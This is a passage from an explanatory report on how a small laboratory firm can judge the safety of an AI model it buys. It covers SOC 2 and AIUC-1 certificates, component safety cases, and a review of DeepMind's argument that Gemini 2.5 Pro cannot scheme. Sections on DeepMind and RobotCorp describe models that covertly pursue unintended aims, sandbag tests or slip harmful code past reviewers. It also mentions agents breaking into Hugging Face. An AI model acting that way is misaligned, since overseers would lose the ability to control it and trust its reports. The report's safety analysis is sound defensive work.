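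Buyers can also check the assessor. Other firms review the quality of accounting firms that do SOC work, and the AICPA's public database lists the status and date of each firm's latest review, according to Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026). Plante Moran also suggests asking whether the auditor has a business relationship with a company that sells compliance software. For AI tests, buyers can judge the tester by the three conditions in AEF-1 (independence, access and transparency).

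### Who pays the assessor and who answers for mistakes

The company being assessed usually chooses and pays its assessor. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC has unusually many roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps customers prepare for the tests, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents that pass.

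AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps AIUC honest, because it loses money if a certified agent causes losses. A podcast summary, Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, makes the same case and says the insurance runs through Lloyd's of London. The argument is good when a mistake leads to a claim, such as an agent ordering $50,000 of the wrong reagent, but much weaker for a biological attack. An insurer's loss normally stops at the policy limit, however many people die, and investigators might never trace the attack to one assistant.

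The pressure for cheap, quick reports has already damaged trust in SOC 2. In March 2026, anonymous former customers of the compliance startup Delve accused it, in DeepDelver's *Delve*, of acting as auditor and writing assessments in advance. They alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Delve denies the allegations and says that independent auditors issue the final reports, according to Infinity Compliance. The AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor.

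If an accounting firm's SOC 2 work looks suspicious, the AICPA tells peer reviewers they may compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests in about five reports by different partners, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. A customer with only one report can't make this comparison, but a report with no details specific to the company is a warning sign.

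An accountant who signs a report without doing the work risks a referral to the state licensing board. An accounting firm can also be liable for false claims that others make on its behalf, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. But an accountant who honestly examined data security gave no opinion on weapons, and would probably not be held responsible for harm from the model's answers. If a certificate proves worthless, liability may fall on the companies that relied on it, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns. AIUC tells banks that outside assurance neither guarantees safety nor transfers their accountability.

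Buyers accept SOC 2 so widely that corporate purchasing departments demand it, though some reject reports obviously copied from a template. AIUC-1 is newer, and Zeltser thinks a seller's clearest reason to get it would be that buyers are asking for it. An AIUC-1 certificate gives access to AIUC's own insurance, but other insurers may not accept it.

### Proposals for independent verification bodies

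Accountants who sign SOC 2 reports need a licence, follow common standards and undergo peer review. AI evaluators have no comparable system, though several proposals would create parts of one. Anthropic proposes requiring developers of the most capable models to test for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators, disclose the results and answer to the government. In Congress, the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would have independent organisations check advanced models. These proposals apply to developers, so they could improve the evidence behind a system card, but they wouldn't provide anyone to test the laboratory firm's assistant.

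The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published draft practices for AI in June 2026. The draft covers certificates and pooled audits, in which several customers examine one supplier together. AIUC wants the board to add that a provider's certificates and system cards don't by themselves show that a particular use is properly set up and controlled. AIUC certifies particular uses, so it would profit from this advice, but the five documents above show why the advice is sound. Pooled audits would suit small deployers better than a right to audit the provider on their own, which a twelve-person firm could never afford to use.

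The Delve allegations suggest that licensing assessors isn't enough, since the reports were supposed to come from licensed accountants. A supervisor of AI evaluators could rerun some of their tests as well as compare their paperwork. If an evaluator had made up 5% of its results, a random sample of 60 would include at least one made-up result about 95% of the time. The supervisor would need access to the same version of the model and would need to repeat each test several times to allow for chance.

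### Cheap trust or expensive paperwork

Certificates can save a lot of duplicated work. Suppose 300 laboratories each spend six hours questioning the firm about data security before they buy. If a SOC 2 report cut this to one hour each, they would save 1,500 hours in total, worth $75,000 at $50 an hour. The report would also be more reliable than the firm's own answers, because an accountant would have checked whether the controls worked. Without a common document, a small seller might lose customers because they had no time to investigate it.

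The objection to these documents is that companies come to treat getting one as the goal. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, sales teams race to get a SOC 2 report, and buyers relax once they have it. If the laboratory firm spent its $10,000 on an audit, it couldn't afford to replay 3,000 conversations or have a biologist read the answers. It would look safer to its customers, even though it would know less about its assistant than if it had run those tests.

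The savings are real where assessors can examine what buyers care about, such as who can access confidential files. The objection is stronger for dangerous capabilities, because none of the three schemes requires its own test for them. A certificate would be more useful if it stated which capability was tested, in which model version, by which elicitation method, and with what result.

With its present budget, the laboratory firm should pay for a SOC 2 report or an AIUC-1 certificate only if customers won't sign without one, and should treat it as a sales expense. The case for AIUC-1 is stronger if the firm lets the assistant send orders by itself, since it would then be paying for quarterly outside tests of the ordering tool.

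## Safety evidence written for reuse by customers

The maker of an industrial valve may not know whether a customer will fit it to a reactor or a car wash, and the customer doesn't know all the ways the valve can fail. Industries that build dangerous machines have long dealt with this by having the maker supply a component safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a part is safe under stated conditions of use. The customer then has to show that its product meets those conditions. A model provider could supply a safety case for its model to the laboratory firm.

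### How other industries sell a part with its safety argument

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. Any part claimed to comply with it must come with a safety manual. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains that both sides need the manual because the manufacturer knows how the part fails, but only the builder of the whole system knows what else is in it, where it will run and how often somebody will inspect it. A valve manufacturer can therefore list the ways a valve might fail but can't say which are dangerous, because a valve that sticks shut is harmless if it controls a fuel line and dangerous if it controls cooling water.

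The association's checklist for a safety manual has 22 items, including each way the part can fail and how often, the functions that should not be used for safety, the environments the part can tolerate, the longest interval between tests, and how to report a fault. For software, the manual focuses on the developers' assumptions and the safe state the software falls back to. The standard requires this manual but not a certificate, so a part with only a certificate doesn't comply.

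Carmakers use a similar arrangement under the standard ISO 26262. A supplier can develop a part, called a "safety element out of context", without knowing which car it will go into. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical manufacturers' association, the supplier has to guess what the car will need and record those guesses as assumed safety requirements. The supplier also lists its assumptions of use, which are conditions the buyer must meet. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) gives timing limits and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle as examples. In *Abbreviations and Definitions*, the chip maker Microchip makes the buyer responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption of use.

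Engineers call this discharging a condition. ZVEI's guide analyses a steering lock that must never engage while the car is moving. If the speed signal wrongly reads zero, the lock could engage on a motorway. Suppose a supplier sold the lock's software on the assumption that a reading of zero is always correct. The carmaker would have to trace where the signal comes from, add a check that rejects lost or corrupted messages, test the check and record the result. If it couldn't do this, under ZVEI's guide it should add another safety measure or treat the part as unsuitable. The carmaker must also deal with any safety requirement the part doesn't cover and make sure that unneeded functions stay off.

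CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026) is the European standard for electronic railway signalling, and its draft includes a clause on managing "safety-related application conditions". It also distinguishes a generic safety case, for a product that many railways might buy, from a specific one for a particular installation. Under the previous edition, which NEN (2018) published in the Netherlands, national railways should accept each other's approvals of generic products, but this doesn't extend to individual installations. Under a template from the Irish rail regulator, CRR, a project can cite a generic case in support, but it can gain acceptance only through its own case.

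A generic case therefore saves the buyer work. The laboratory firm would still have to judge its own assistant, but it would no longer have to guess which facts about the assistant the provider's safety results depend on.

### DeepMind's case and its reviewers

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued first that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is, where it is running and who is watching. It then argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities. DeepMind supported the first claim with published work and its own reasoning about threats, and the second with tests on practice tasks.

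*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examines this argument. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind and set out to show that the system wasn't safe to deploy, to counter the bias of people who write their own safety case. They still found DeepMind's case unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses.

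The reviewers couldn't establish exactly what the case covered. DeepMind's paper didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory it would have when deployed.

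The reviewers disputed the claim that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' own threshold. But the CrowdStrike update shows that one change can pass ordinary checks and still cause enormous damage. A scheming model might need to get only one such change approved.

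The reviewers also thought DeepMind had read too much into its tests. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini was less stealthy than the best humans on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the same claim about real use. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support, and two others pointed weakly the other way. DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging. The reviewers added that safety engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, which would take about three billion clean tests by the 3/n rule.

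DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but it named no measurable change that would invalidate the conclusion sooner. The reviewers point out that every developer is working to make its models better at planning and at understanding their situation, because these abilities make a model more useful.

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or meant it as research. Several of the gaps are easier to excuse if it was research, but they would matter a great deal to a customer who relied on the case.

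### The RobotCorp trial

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues then tried to use DeepMind's case as a customer would. They invented RobotCorp, a company whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The company will accept at most $10 million in harm from the agent's code and only a very low risk of physical injury.

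They ran into three obstacles. The first was that DeepMind had made its claim for use inside Google, and assumed that Google's staff and systems would be watching the model. RobotCorp would not get that oversight when it bought the model. Barrett and colleagues observe that DeepMind's argument was therefore partly about control, though DeepMind presented it as being about what the model was unable to do.

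The threshold for harm was also far too high for RobotCorp. The reviewers had assumed $1 billion, so a failure that cost the company $500 million, 50 times its limit, would still be consistent with DeepMind's claim. DeepMind had not set the $1 billion threshold, but elsewhere it describes severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", which would exclude almost anything that could happen to one robotics company.

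Finally, nobody had resolved the objections to the case, including some that DeepMind had raised itself. RobotCorp would have inherited them all.

The team responded by narrowing the plan from general use of Gemini across the company to a coding agent for the product developers. It assumed the agent might be scheming and designed controls to catch or contain harmful code. Every change would have to match an approved request, and several independent tools would check it. If a change affected safety, two people would also review the code without first seeing the agent's explanation. Physical limits on the robots would protect people if harmful code still got through.

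The new claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The team allotted a quarter of that risk, 1 in 40,000, to scheming. To show this directly under the 3/n rule, RobotCorp would need about 120,000 three-month deployments without unacceptable harm from scheming, so the claim would have to rest on evidence that each control works. The team had no such evidence, because nobody had built the controls. The team also acknowledged that it hadn't derived the 1 in 10,000 figure from anything.

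RobotCorp therefore postponed the decision on whether to deploy the agent. Its head of product development would first decide whether to pay for building the controls and collecting the evidence.

In this role-played study, four people, with support from two others, worked on an imaginary company for 12 weeks and left much of the safety case in draft. They didn't compare the cost of the controls with the benefit of faster programming. Barrett and Bloomfield had also worked on the earlier review, so the trial doesn't independently confirm its objections. Since DeepMind hadn't written its case for customers, the trial can't show how well a purpose-written one would work. It does show that any customer would have trouble reusing a safety case that depends on the developer's own staff and covers only disasters.

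### What a provider could supply

Barrett and colleagues report that developers of the most advanced models don't currently supply component safety cases. The researchers ask providers to state the conditions under which a safety claim holds and what the customer must do. They also ask providers to describe how the model can fail or be attacked, so that customers don't have to discover this themselves. Finally, they ask providers to publish capability results in a form that helps customers decide how strong their controls must be, and to identify the exact configuration tested.

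*Lessons from External Review* adds details a reader would need to judge the tests: the prompts and tools, the threshold for success and the reason for it, any precautions against sandbagging, and the changes that would invalidate the result. It also recommends that developers identify the weakest parts of their argument.

For the laboratory firm, the most important claims could fit on one page. This invented example covers help with a known biological weapon:

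| Part | What the provider writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | A user who deliberately seeks help with a known biological weapon has at most a 1% chance of getting usable help before the provider blocks that user |
| Version | Model M of 1 December 2026 with biology filter 3, at medium reasoning effort |
| Conditions | The product calls the provider's own API and sends a separate ID for each user. The model can search documents but has no other tools. The documents contain no protocols for organisms on the provider's list. Users write in English |
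| Evidence | Specialists made 3,000 independent attempts and got no usable help. The provider blocked all of 600 simulated attackers by their fifth attempt. An outside assessor saw the full records of both tests |
| Customer's duties | Confirm that each user works for the laboratory. Check the conditions before release and every month. Report suspicious conversations within a day |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or immediately if the model, filter, reasoning effort or tools change |

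The 1% is the sum of the limits from the two tests. In the first, all 3,000 attempts failed, so by the 3/n rule the chance of success is at most 1 in 1,000 per attempt, or 0.5% over five attempts. In the second, none of the 600 simulated attackers got past the fifth attempt without a block, so the chance that a user does is at most 0.5%. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the two together have at least 90%. Both assume that the tests resemble what real attackers would do.

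The condition about user IDs shows why a customer can't rely on the claim without checking its conditions. If the firm sent all its traffic under one ID, the provider couldn't block one user without blocking everybody. Someone who managed 500 attempts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, would have about a 39% chance of getting help at least once.

The firm could meet this condition by creating two test users, asking the provider to block one and confirming that the other still works. It could search its customers' documents for the listed organisms and exclude any laboratory that works with them. It could also check the model's name in its logs, although only attestation would give it direct evidence of which version it was using.

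Other conditions might be harder to meet. If a tenth of the conversations were in Portuguese, the firm would fail the language condition. It could keep those users on the old model, translate their questions into English for the new model, or ask the provider for Portuguese tests. Translation would be an additional safety measure of the kind ZVEI describes, and the firm would have to test it.

The ordering tool would also break a condition, even if the assistant could only draft orders. Before adding it, the firm would have to either get the provider to extend the claim or produce its own evidence that the tool gives an attacker no extra help. The page doesn't cover invented control experiments, so the firm would still have to replay its own conversations.

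### Trade secrets and legal risk

A provider has good reasons not to publish everything, since the full record of an attempt to get weapons advice could help the next attacker, and the details of a filter could help someone avoid it. Other industries also keep designs confidential. Under IEC 61508, an independent assessor examines the confidential design and the buyer gets the safety manual. *Lessons from External Review* recommends a similar split, in which the developer says that restricted evidence exists, explains which part of the argument depends on it, and shows it to trusted reviewers.

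The laboratory firm would lose little by not seeing the prompts or the records of the 3,000 attempts. It couldn't judge them itself, and a review taking four person-months would cost about $31,000 at $50 an hour, three times its budget. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the prompts, but not the version, the conditions or the expiry date.

Liability may be a bigger obstacle. A customer could use a precise safety claim against the provider in court, whereas a system card makes no promise about the customer's product. A cautious provider might therefore attach conditions that nobody can meet, such as that no user has harmful intentions, so that any failure would be the customer's fault. The 61508 Association warns of impressive claims that the small print cancels.

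As a safeguard, the firm could accept a condition on a safety claim only if it can check the condition and has the means to meet it. It could agree to send a separate ID for each user, for example, but not to know what each user intends. If the provider insists on a condition the firm can't meet, the firm should treat the claim as worthless. Clear conditions could also protect the provider, because they would make it easier to show that a customer had switched something off or added a tool. Providers may still choose not to provide such evidence, and a firm with twelve employees has little power to make them.

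### Keeping up with new models

The review of DeepMind's case took three months, longer than the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. A long assessment is easier to justify for a car part, which may stay in production for years.

A provider wouldn't have to start again each time. It could keep the same threat, argument structure and most of the conditions, then repeat the tests and publish a new page. RobotCorp's plan shows what a customer could do while it waits. After any change to the model, the software around it or its permissions, the agent could still propose code but not merge it until the company had repeated its checks. The laboratory firm could keep the old model, or limit the new one to routine questions, until the new page arrived. Keeping the old model only works if the provider leaves it available for long enough.

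Having AI write each new safety case would be faster still, but Barrett and colleagues warn that the result may look coherent without anyone understanding it. They propose that the person making the decision write down what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. The head of the laboratory firm can leave the workings of the biology filter to an assessor who has tested it, but needs to understand why every user must have a separate ID. Otherwise, a programmer might remove the IDs to simplify the software.

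### When a model is no longer incapable

The most convenient safety argument for customers is that a model can't do something dangerous, because, if true, it holds no matter who is watching the model. But Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable models, and cite the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. An argument that a model is safe because its aims are good would be just as convenient, but they know of no developer that has made one as a component safety case.

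For known biological weapons, the change already affects the laboratory firm. Anthropic already treats the model behind Fable as able to help with them, so an honest claim about Fable has to depend on filters and account checks, as the one-page example does. Such a claim is weaker because filters can change overnight and the customer runs some of the controls. It also requires more work from the customer, and RobotCorp's team found it hard to design controls and prove that they worked.

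When a model's safety depends on how customers use it, component safety cases are harder to write but also more necessary. Customers can't do their part unless the provider tells them what conditions they need to meet.

The firm could also choose a less capable model. If a provider had good evidence that an older or smaller model couldn't help with a weapon even with its safeguards off, the firm would have fewer conditions to meet and less to recheck after a filter change. With a weaker model, the assistant might diagnose fewer dying cell cultures, but the firm can measure that loss with its 200 troubleshooting problems. If the loss is small, the weaker model is probably the better choice.
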